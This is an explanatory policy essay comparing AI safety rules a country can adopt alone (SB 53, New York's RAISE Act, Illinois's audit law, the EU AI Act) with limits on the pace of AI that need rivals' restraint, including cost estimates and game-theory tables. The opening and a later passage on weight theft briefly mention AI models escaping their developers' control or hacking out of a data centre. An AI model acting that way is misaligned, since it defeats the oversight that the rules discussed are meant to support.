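# AI safety minimums that a country can adopt alone, and limits on the pace of AI that depend on its rivals

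## Two kinds of rule, and why it matters whether rivals follow

A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot follow some months behind. A company or state programme at that leading edge is usually called a frontier developer. Lawmakers who fear what such models might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping their developers' control, can write two broad kinds of rule. A safety floor is a legal minimum that every covered developer must meet, such as risk testing, a published safety plan, incident reports or audits. It does not cap capability or speed. A pace limit restricts how fast or how far AI capability advances, for example by capping training compute (the total computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP),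 imposing a moratorium or requiring a delay.

A common view is that a country loses little by adopting AI safety minimums alone, but that limits on the pace of AI require matching restraint from rivals, because a country that slows down alone lets them catch up or pull ahead.

### Two floors and two limits

California's SB 53 is a safety minimum already in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains,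 among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), what it does if the model could, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

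SB 53 doesn't require any particular test or set a pass mark. The developer picks its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for ignoring them. A developer that honestly published a weak framework and followed it would probably not break any rule.

Requiring audits adds an outside check. Illinois was the third state to pass a law of this kind, after California and New York, and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in January 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied, but the audit provision does not require it to certify that the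 model itself is safe. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These are American state laws, but a national minimum could take the same form.

A cap on training compute would work quite differently, even if it borrowed the same number. Under SB 53, a developer that crosses 10^26 operations takes on duties and may keep going. Under a cap it would have to stop there. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a leading and a following country, offers a compact way to see what this does to progress. The speed of progress is

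dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where F is the capability of the best models, K is installed compute, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research when models of capability F help with it. Gan assumes, without estimating it, that ε is one half, so four times the research compute gives only twice the speed. Run the same sum backwards and a rule that takes away three quarters of research compute halves the speed. For comparison, the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that floors like SB 53 add about 1% to training costs. If all of that came out of research compute, progress would slow by about half a percent. And because φ rises as models improve, a fixed cap on research compute slows progress without stopping it. A cap on the size of single training runs would bite less evenly still, since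 developers could spend the spare compute on many smaller experiments.

A moratorium temporarily stops AI development. According to its FAQ, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten essay, the campaign group Pause AI primarily wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

Some proposals have features of both kinds of rule. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold and for the government to have the power to block releases that present unacceptable risks. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. His proposal does not cap capability, so it counts as a floor, but a model that fails the test reaches the market late or never.

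### Who holds the common view, and who doubts it

The argument that a country can adopt safety minimums alone without losing much ground to rivals is older than any of these laws. *Regulate or Compete?*, published in 2023 by the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, argued that audits and reporting duties would barely slow research, so the United States did not have to choose between guardrails and its lead over China. The Astral Codex Ten essay reaches the same conclusion with numbers, and adds that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one anyway.

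More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

Amodei's proposals follow the same split. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic has committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate to limit the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this, and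 an attempt at global coordination would follow. He argued that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Some people doubt each part of the common view, though, and Amodei partly shares their doubts. In his essay on policy, he argues that rules on testing and security would be more effective, and less of a burden on industry, if countries coordinated them. Safety minimums may therefore be practical for a country to adopt alone, but much more valuable if other countries adopted them too.

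The doubt about pace limits comes from a Substack essay, *America First*. Many people in the American industry say that Chinese labs advance largely by training on the outputs of American models. If so, slower American progress should slow Chinese progress too, and the United States might be able to slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. *America First* calls this speculation, and the evidence is mostly a few social-media posts. Still, it is hard to argue both that China advances by copying American models and that it would overtake the United States if American labs paused, without saying how much of China's progress is copied.

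### Cost, reach and surviving benefit

Whether a country can adopt a rule alone depends on three quantities. Calling the rule a minimum or a limit does not determine any of them.

A rule's effect on a country's competitive position depends partly on its relative burden, meaning how much time or money it takes from domestic developers compared with foreign ones. A test that costs every developer in the world the same amount changes nobody's rank, however expensive it is. A rich company can pay for more auditors, but a required six-month delay lasts six months for every company the law covers. The damage from a given delay also depends on how far ahead the country was, which is why *Regulate or Compete?* treats the size of the American lead as a separate variable from the burden of regulation.

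Rules also differ in reach, meaning whether they bind foreigners who sell in the country. One that does is a market-access condition. The Illinois bill forbids any large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. On its wording, a large developer in Hangzhou that offered such a model to customers in Chicago would have to file, as would one in San Francisco. A compute cap in its usual form has no such reach, because it governs what happens in data centres and a legislature has no power over those abroad. A country could instead forbid the sale of any model whose training exceeded the cap. That would bind foreign sellers, but a foreign developer could still train the model, use it at home and sell it elsewhere.

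The last is surviving benefit, which is how much of the rule's safety gain remains if nobody follows. Suppose two countries each run one frontier programme, and each programme has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. The total risk is 19%. If one country adopts a floor that halves its own programme's risk, the total falls to 14.5%. If both do, it falls to 9.75%. Acting alone therefore achieves a little under half of the joint gain, which may be enough to justify the floor if it imposes little burden.

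Pace limits do worse on this count because they work by giving researchers and institutions extra months to prepare before a dangerous capability exists, and those months shrink or disappear if a rival builds it anyway. In some of Gan's simulations, the net benefit is negative. While the follower races, two domestic rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a lag on R&D models, lower the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raise the world's. Both slow the leader late in the run-up to very capable AI, so the follower can catch up just when the models are most dangerous. Gan contrasts them with rules that spread the delay over the whole period. The inputs come from a scenario, not from measurements, so the result is useful as a warning about timing but is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

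### The prisoner's dilemma, and how a cheap rule gets out of it

The fear behind the demand for reciprocity has a standard form in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each choose sensibly end up with a result that both dislike. Here are two countries deciding whether to slow down:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States slows down** | Both are safer and neither loses ground | The United States loses ground and much of the danger remains |
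| **The United States races** | China loses ground and much of the danger remains | Neither gains ground and the danger is greatest |

If the United States cares more about its position than about the extra danger, racing looks better whatever China does. It lets the United States pull further ahead if China slows down and avoid losing ground if China races. The same reasoning holds for China, so both race and end up in the bottom right of the table, though both would have preferred the top left.

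Whether countries face a dilemma depends on how much the rule costs. Suppose that each country's adoption of a rule is worth 3 units of safety to both countries, and that only the adopter bears the cost. If the cost is 1, adopting leaves a country 2 units better off than holding out, whether or not its rival adopts, so it should adopt either way. The dilemma arises at a cost of 5, where adopting leaves a country 2 units worse off than holding out whatever its rival does, but joint adoption would leave each country 1 unit ahead (6 minus 5). Above a cost of 6, the rule is not worth having even if both countries adopt it. A safety minimum that costs little can therefore avoid this dilemma, and a market-access condition helps by making foreign developers share the cost.

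Even a rule that burdens a country only slightly isn't worth adopting unilaterally if the benefit arrives only when both countries act. A country that adopted it alone would lose 1 and gain nothing. But each would adopt the rule if it were sure the other would, so a credible promise might be enough. Gan's account of a mutual pause is less encouraging. Both countries gain from the pause, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret, and mutual racing is also a stable outcome.

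### Leader, close follower, large market

The table treats the two countries as interchangeable, but in reality the United States is ahead. Most frontier developers are within reach of its law, so a safety minimum there keeps much of its benefit even if no other country follows. The United States also has some room to slow down, since democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, according to Anthropic, which is itself competing in the race. Its restraint may slow other countries too, by reducing diffusion, the progress followers make by learning from, copying or stealing the leader's work. But a pace limit that outlasts the country's lead would give up first place. President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down on roughly those grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

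China is the close follower. If it alone limited its pace, American companies would still set the frontier, and the world would get almost none of the benefit of a slowdown. A Chinese safety floor would do more, because Chinese labs publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios notes that these models push advanced capabilities beyond any one government's control. If China required labs to test them before publication, it would reduce a danger that other countries can do little about afterwards. Beijing has accepted costly domestic rules without waiting for other countries to do the same. *Regulate or Compete?* cites a 2022 regulation that made companies submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms, and a 2021 overhaul of the technology industry that cost the industry $1 trillion in market value. The motive was largely political control, so these cases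 are only limited evidence that Beijing would act alone on AI safety. A follower also has reason to distrust a mutual pause, since a freeze at today's capabilities would keep the leader ahead. Alberto reports that the Chinese response to Amodei's essay was to call it a "Cold War playbook".

Because the European Union has few frontier developers, a European cap on training compute would hold back few European companies and leave nearly all frontier training unaffected. The EU's influence comes from the size of its market. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that make developers assess and disclose their risks. How much safety the EU's rules provide depends mainly on whether American and Chinese companies accept them in order to sell in Europe. If those companies stay away, European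 businesses and consumers get the best models late or not at all.

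## What a safety floor costs the country that imposes it

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety floor for frontier developers, so an estimate of what a floor costs can start from their laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on March 27, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028.

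### What the three laws require

All three laws put their heavier duties on the same companies, because New York and Illinois use SB 53's revenue and compute thresholds. The table lists the main duties, based on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly.

| Duty | Where it applies | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
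| Publish and follow a safety framework on ten set topics, and review it yearly | All three | Staff, and compute for any tests the framework promises |
| Publish a report with each new model, including the results of risk assessments | All three | Staff |
| Send the state a summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | All three | Staff |
| Report critical safety incidents | California within 15 days, New York and Illinois within 72 hours | Staff on call |
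| Run an anonymous channel for worried employees, with monthly updates to whoever used it | California and Illinois | Staff |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | New York and Illinois | Money |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Money and staff time |

Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws don't require a developer to run any particular test, so the compute bill depends on the commitments in the developer's own framework. None of the three laws imposes a waiting period before a release. The report on a new model is due by the day the model comes out, so a release is delayed only if the report isn't ready. A developer can include the report in the system card, the technical document that labs usually publish with a model.

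Lawyers disagree about how much work the overlap between the three states' laws adds. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". On the core duties, I find the first reading more convincing because the lists of framework topics are almost identical and one document could probably serve all three states. A lawyer who must file the forms may find it less convincing.

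The filing rules do differ, since Illinois requires companies to renew their disclosure statements every year and New York every two years. But a company would presumably build its incident process around the 72-hour deadline, which would also meet California's. The third law therefore costs much less than the first did.

The fees are probably small too. New York and Illinois will divide their costs among the large developers, while California pays its own. The California Legislature's official analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), covers the state's costs but gives no figure for developers. It says the state office that receives incident reports may need "low millions of dollars annually" and calls the Department of Justice's enforcement costs unknown but potentially significant. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts roughly five to eight companies under SB 53.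 If an office costs $3 million a year and that many companies share the bill, each pays between $375,000 and $600,000, which is about a tenth of a percent of revenue even for the smallest company covered.

Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million in New York and Illinois, three times California's maximum. The fines loosely limit the cost of compliance, because a company could break the law and pay the fine if complying would cost far more and it could tolerate the publicity. This option also makes the laws weaker as safety measures.

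### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to add up these costs in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, since it pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training.

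Alexander then asked people who work at AI labs whether this seemed right. They told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for third-party audits and technology to track where chips are, the demands he expected next. He estimated that America has ten times as much computing power as China. If every training run costs 2% more, the same money buys a run about 9.8 times the size of China's best instead of 10 times.

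The estimate depends most on the $25 billion figure, which Alexander forecast before OpenAI released GPT-6. If a frontier run costs $2.5 billion, the same $25 million of testing is 1% of that, and the labs' tenfold allowance would bring it to 10%. He concedes that he could be off by that much. The calculation also compares yearly budgets with a training run that happens once. A company that trains several large models a year could spread the $25 million over all of them, though it would also have more models to test.

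His allowance for later demands looks generous so far. Illinois has since required audits, but 1% of a $25 billion training run is $250 million, over twelve times what he thinks METR and Apollo together spend in a year. An annual compliance audit would have to be extraordinarily thorough to cost that much.

The result hardly depends on the advantage being tenfold. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. A 2% cost shrinks either ratio by 2%. This calculation assumes that Chinese developers face no comparable cost, which makes it a worst case for the United States.

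### From money to time

A lead in AI is usually counted in months, so it helps to convert the cost into delay. Suppose that the compute a developer can afford for a training run grows g-fold every year, and that a safety floor adds a proportion c to the cost of each run. The developer's budget now buys a run smaller by a factor of 1 + c. It can reach the original size by waiting until growth has made up the difference, which takes

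delay in months = 12 · ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result for fivefold growth, which is an assumption, and for a much slower twofold growth.

| Added cost | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year | Delay if it grows 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 hours | 13 hours |
| 1% | 2 days | 5 days |
| 2% | 4.5 days | 10 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 50 days |

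If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold compute advantage is a lead of about 17 months, which fits Alexander's estimate of one to two years. His 2% cost would shorten that lead by four or five days. The same cost would take more time off the lead if growth were slower, because the developer would need longer to make up the shortfall.

A mandatory 30-day hold delays a developer by 30 days, however rich it is. To set the developer back as much through expense alone, a safety floor would have to add about 14% to the cost of training. If the hold applies only to selling a model, the developer can still use the model internally and train the next one, so its research may lose much less than 30 days. If the developer had to wait before starting each new training run, it would lose another 30 days with every generation.

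### What the budget leaves out

Rohit Krishnan replied to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He accepts most of Alexander's premises but thinks the arithmetic measures the wrong thing, because it treats testing as a separate activity that a company can buy and set aside. He argues that no organisation can separate testing from its other work so cleanly, and that the resulting "coordination friction" slows how quickly a company can try things and improve them. His example is Facebook, whose legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but which he believes puts a far greater strain on the business than that share suggests.

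This is a little unfair to Alexander, whose 1% already includes the labs' tenfold allowance for complexity and delay. Still, the formula above doesn't capture friction, which would behave differently from a spending cost. If compliance stays at 1% of the cost of training, the developer stays two days behind where it would have been. If compliance instead makes all of its research 1% slower, it falls nearly four days further behind every year. At 10% slower, it loses over five weeks a year and nearly four months in three years, which would be a serious loss for a country with a short lead.

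Nobody in this exchange has measured the slowdown. Krishnan doesn't say how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down, and he grants that they probably prevent enough trouble to be worth having. Alexander's tenfold figure comes from informal conversations with unnamed people.

The developers' own statements suggest that SB 53 adds little friction, because the large labs were already doing most of what it requires. In a letter of support, reprinted in the California Legislature's analysis, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. Krishnan also says the major labs already spend enormous sums on evaluations and monitoring. If so, most of the friction would exist without the law. Anthropic isn't neutral, though, since a rule that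 copies its existing practices burdens it less than it burdens a competitor with looser ones.

But Anthropic also warned in its letter that, without the law, labs could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. On that view, the law adds little burden today because companies would do the work anyway. In a tighter race, when they would otherwise cut back, it would impose a greater burden but also do more for safety.

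Three industry groups, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. In their letter, as reprinted in the analysis, they called quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary and a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. They also asked for more flexibility on the 15-day deadline and for 60 days to correct violations. These complaints concern administrative burden, and the letter includes no estimate of money or time lost. The groups also objected that the revenue threshold exempts smaller developers of powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A floor that applies only to high-revenue companies could burden the leaders and spare a close competitor, even one that sells in the same market.

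More speculatively, Krishnan wonders whether the brilliant 22-year-olds whom labs want to recruit would be interested in more compliance. A reader who knows many AI researchers disagreed in a comment under the essay, writing that most of them want to build very capable AI with some care and that many have moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities. This observation covers only one person's acquaintances, but it suggests that a reputation for caution can attract staff as well as put them off.

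Krishnan thinks speed would become far more valuable if AI systems started to improve themselves. He sets out five uncertainties, including how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, and how long China needs to catch up. Dividing each into four rough levels gives 1,024 possible worlds. He asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to assign them probabilities, and doesn't claim the results are accurate. In the worst branch of his analysis, AI systems improve themselves, the race with China is close, every month matters, and safety rules slow the United States meaningfully. If the American lead is durable, he thinks even a six-month delay might be fine.

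In Gan's model, losing 1% of research compute slows progress by half a percent, whether or not AI is helping with the research. Two years of progress would therefore take at most about four days longer. Each day matters more with self-improvement, because the leader's models may improve more in four days near the end than they did in months at the start. Krishnan's worst case therefore requires either a lead so short that a few days decide the race, or friction well above what the developers' statements suggest.

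He doesn't claim that existing laws meet that condition, and he writes that most current proposals "don't seem to yet cause that effect". He favours whistleblower protection and testing before release, and worries mainly about future regulation.

### Whether the rules accumulate

Krishnan calls regulation a ratchet that turns only one way, and points to finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks. The short history of state AI laws only partly fits this pattern. SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and late amendments weakened it further before it passed. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York then amended its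 own law to bring it closer to California's, which narrowed the group of large developers with extra duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Since SB 53 passed, however, states have adopted stricter rules. New York and Illinois chose a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations, and Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped. Cooley (2026) sees a broader shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them prove that their processes work. New York's new AI office can also add rules without another vote in the legislature. But developers have had some success bargaining over the details. Capitol News Illinois reported that Illinois lawmakers clarified the audit rules in response to concerns from Anthropic and others, and moved the start from 2027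 to 2028. All three laws also allow a federal standard to replace their incident reporting, so a national floor could remove some of the duplication.

Accumulating rules would cost much more if they spread from a handful of developers to the businesses that use AI. Alexander defends laws for developers like SB 53 but criticises Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires yearly impact assessments from institutions such as schools and hospitals that use AI to make decisions. He expects China to compete mainly through widespread use of AI, so he thinks such rules could do real harm to the American position.

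Official estimates for another set of California rules show how such costs add up. These rules cover privacy, cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, not frontier safety. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, goes through the state's calculation for automated decisions. The calculation assumes that each business needs 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000 in the first year. A version of the article on the forum LessWrong quotes the totals, which are $835 million in the first year for the automated-decision rules and about $3.4 billion for the whole package. In later years, the package is estimated to cost roughly $460 million to $930 million a year.

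The article criticises the state for averaging its low, medium and high scenarios instead of giving a best guess for the upper bound, so the true cost could be well above these totals. Even these totals imply that tens of thousands of businesses would pay for the automated-decision rules alone. A frontier safety law could cost each company it covers a thousand times more than those rules would cost each business and still cost the economy less, because it covers so few companies. The figures are weak evidence of how much a rule would slow work inside an AI lab, but they show that the number of businesses covered can affect the total cost more than how demanding a rule sounds.

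### Whether a floor could help in the race

Alexander calls the cost small, and he also argues that nobody can yet tell whether safety rules slow the United States down or speed it up relative to China. His main reason is that safety measures can also help prevent the theft of a model's weights. A rival that steals the weights gets the result of a training run without paying for one, and measures that stop an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also help keep spies out. He calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books.

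The enacted text supports that argument only modestly. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe and follow its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", but it sets no minimum level of security. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, or leads to a catastrophe that the law covers in other ways. If a foreign agency quietly copied a model, the developer might have nothing to report under that part of the law. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

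Krishnan also doubts the premise. He writes that labs already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and he doesn't think theft is driving Chinese progress at the moment. The industry groups saw a risk that the laws could themselves attract hackers, through the quarterly summaries that developers send to the state. To limit this risk, California keeps the summaries out of public records, and Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and restrict their note-taking.

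A safety floor that barely slows research needs to provide only a little protection to be worthwhile in the race. As a rough illustration, suppose that stolen weights would save a rival six months. A floor that delays the country by two days would offset that delay if it lowered the chance of theft by a little over one percentage point. If Krishnan is right about friction, and the floor slows research by 10%, it would have to lower the chance by about 20 points in a year to offset the delay, which is a lot to expect from a requirement to describe one's own security.

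Alexander's other main reason is that a mild law might save the industry time by preventing a small AI disaster, which could cause a panic and much harsher rules, as the September 11 attacks did for aviation. If the panic would stop American training for six months, the break-even points are the same as for theft, but they are easier to reach because the laws deal with accidents and misuse more directly than with espionage. But American rules wouldn't prevent a disaster caused by a foreign model they don't cover, and such a disaster could set off the same panic in the United States.

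## How market access carries a floor abroad

A country can bring foreign models under its safety floor by attaching the duties to sales instead of development. The EU did this in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act covers companies anywhere if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, as Almada (2025) notes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* A foreign lab that offers a model to European customers therefore has the same duties as Mistral, the French developer.

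Suppose a safety test costs €10 million. If the EU required it of everyone who trains a model in Europe, Mistral would pay and its foreign competitors would not. Requiring it of everyone who sells a model in Europe would make them all pay, so Mistral would face little disadvantage.

The burden still isn't equal worldwide. A rule might keep each new model from European customers for a month. If Mistral earned 60% of its revenue in Europe and an American lab earned 20%, the delay would affect about 5% of Mistral's yearly revenue but less than 2% of the American lab's. The American lab could also leave Europe, which Mistral can hardly do.

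### Bradford's five conditions

Foreign companies sometimes apply EU rules to all their customers, even where the EU doesn't require it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules abroad the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies follow the rules worldwide and de jure when other governments copy them. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had both effects. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reports that Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards across their global markets and that the law inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

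Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large enough that companies want to be in it, and its regulators must be able to design and enforce rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must target something inelastic, which roughly means that business doesn't move or shrink in response. The product must also be non-divisible, meaning that a company can't cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

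Frontier models meet the first condition less fully than websites do. Alex Engler notes in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the EU has about 450 million consumers. A website can serve one more of them for almost nothing, but an AI lab has to use scarce computing power for every customer. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research institute GovAI, lists compute shortages among the reasons for late European launches. A lab that can sell all its capacity elsewhere gives up less by staying out of Europe.

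The EU has limited capacity to regulate AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a panel of 60 scientific experts to advise it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That may be enough to read what the labs submit, but it is a small team for testing the models independently.

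The rules are strict, at least on paper. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. According to Arab 48, developers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. California lets developers decide which tests to run.

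In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung use "inelastic" to mean that buyers keep buying even if compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. Crum uses it for producers who can't easily take their business elsewhere. A lab can't escape a European rule on sales by moving its data centres, because its European customers stay in Europe. But it can launch there later, and some of its customers can switch to a free model.

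Non-divisibility depends on which stage of development a rule affects. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for cases where a company has to change something fundamental early on and then maintain two lines of technology. A frontier lab serves the whole world with a few large models, so it would gain little by securing the weights or testing for dangerous capabilities only in Europe. A label, a consent screen or a missing feature is much easier to confine to one region.

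A company's choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Suppose that Europe brings in a yearly profit of E before the costs of the rule, and that complying there costs k. Keeping a separate European version costs a further d, while selling the compliant version everywhere would lose the company q in other markets. It applies the rule worldwide if

q ≤ d and k + q ≤ E

If a separate version is cheaper (d is less than q), the company makes one when k + d is no more than E, and leaves Europe when k + d is more than E. A safety test has a very small q, because a customer in Ohio loses nothing if the model has passed a test to enter Europe. Rules that make a product less useful have a large q, so companies are less likely to apply them outside Europe.

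### The forecast and its critics

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, that parts of it would spread by both routes. They expected the strongest de facto effect among "high-risk" systems, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Their examples included medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought the effect less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. The draft contained no special duties for general-purpose models, but they noted that lawmakers might add some. They also noted that developers might want anything built on their models to meet EU requirements by default.

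They described four ways the law could spread de jure. Governments might copy it because they thought it was good, or because the EU promoted it in international negotiations. Companies that already followed it might prefer the same rules at home. The EU could also reward imitation through trade rules. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy parts of the Act, since it had borrowed from EU law before.

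Engler expected a more limited effect. He agreed that manufacturers would often follow the rules worldwide, because running different production lines for different countries is expensive. But he expected foreign companies and governments to help write the technical standards, so Europe would not set them alone. A global software platform such as LinkedIn can't easily separate its European users from the rest, so changes to its algorithms would probably apply everywhere. But a company that builds separate hiring tools for each client could follow the EU's rules only in Europe. He expected chatbots on most websites to tell users worldwide that they were talking to a machine, but thought this would change little.

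A frontier model is closer to LinkedIn, because one model serves customers in many countries. But the tools other businesses build on it can be as local as Engler's hiring software. His argument therefore casts more doubt on whether rules for AI users will spread than on whether a safety floor for frontier developers will.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the Act to spread but argue that its design protects rights weakly and that countries copying the Act would copy this weakness. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the form of product-safety law. Under the Act, companies usually check their own high-risk systems against technical requirements.

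The criticism is weaker for frontier safety, because testing a model for dangerous capabilities is much more like product testing than judging whether it respects people's rights is. But relying on companies' own word is a problem here too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a complaint, made in an open letter to EU leaders, that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

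### What companies have done

Most of the leading American labs have accepted the EU's floor. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help companies that make general-purpose models comply with its AI Act, with a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter. It does not list Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

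Signatories to the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

These signatures are good evidence that a floor can reach foreign developers, but weaker evidence that it changed how they work. The big labs were probably already following much of the code, as Anthropic said they were with SB 53. If so, the EU mainly made existing practices harder to drop.

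GovAI examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases to regulation. Data protection was the main obstacle, especially for models that handle images, sound or video. The most capable model of the day came late only once, although critics often warn that strict rules will keep the best models out of Europe. In that case, Anthropic took 71 days to bring the Claude 3 Opus web app to the EU, but developers there could build on the model from the start.

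GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The safety floor seems to have caused little delay in Europe by May 2026, but its effect under enforcement is still unknown.

The AI products unavailable to Europeans in autumn 2026 were mostly assistants. Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). OpenAI later opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the European Economic Area, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Apple's dispute over Siri concerns the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to open up to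 other companies' services, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. Apple argues that opening up would expose users' data, while a European spokesperson said the decision to withhold Siri was Apple's alone.

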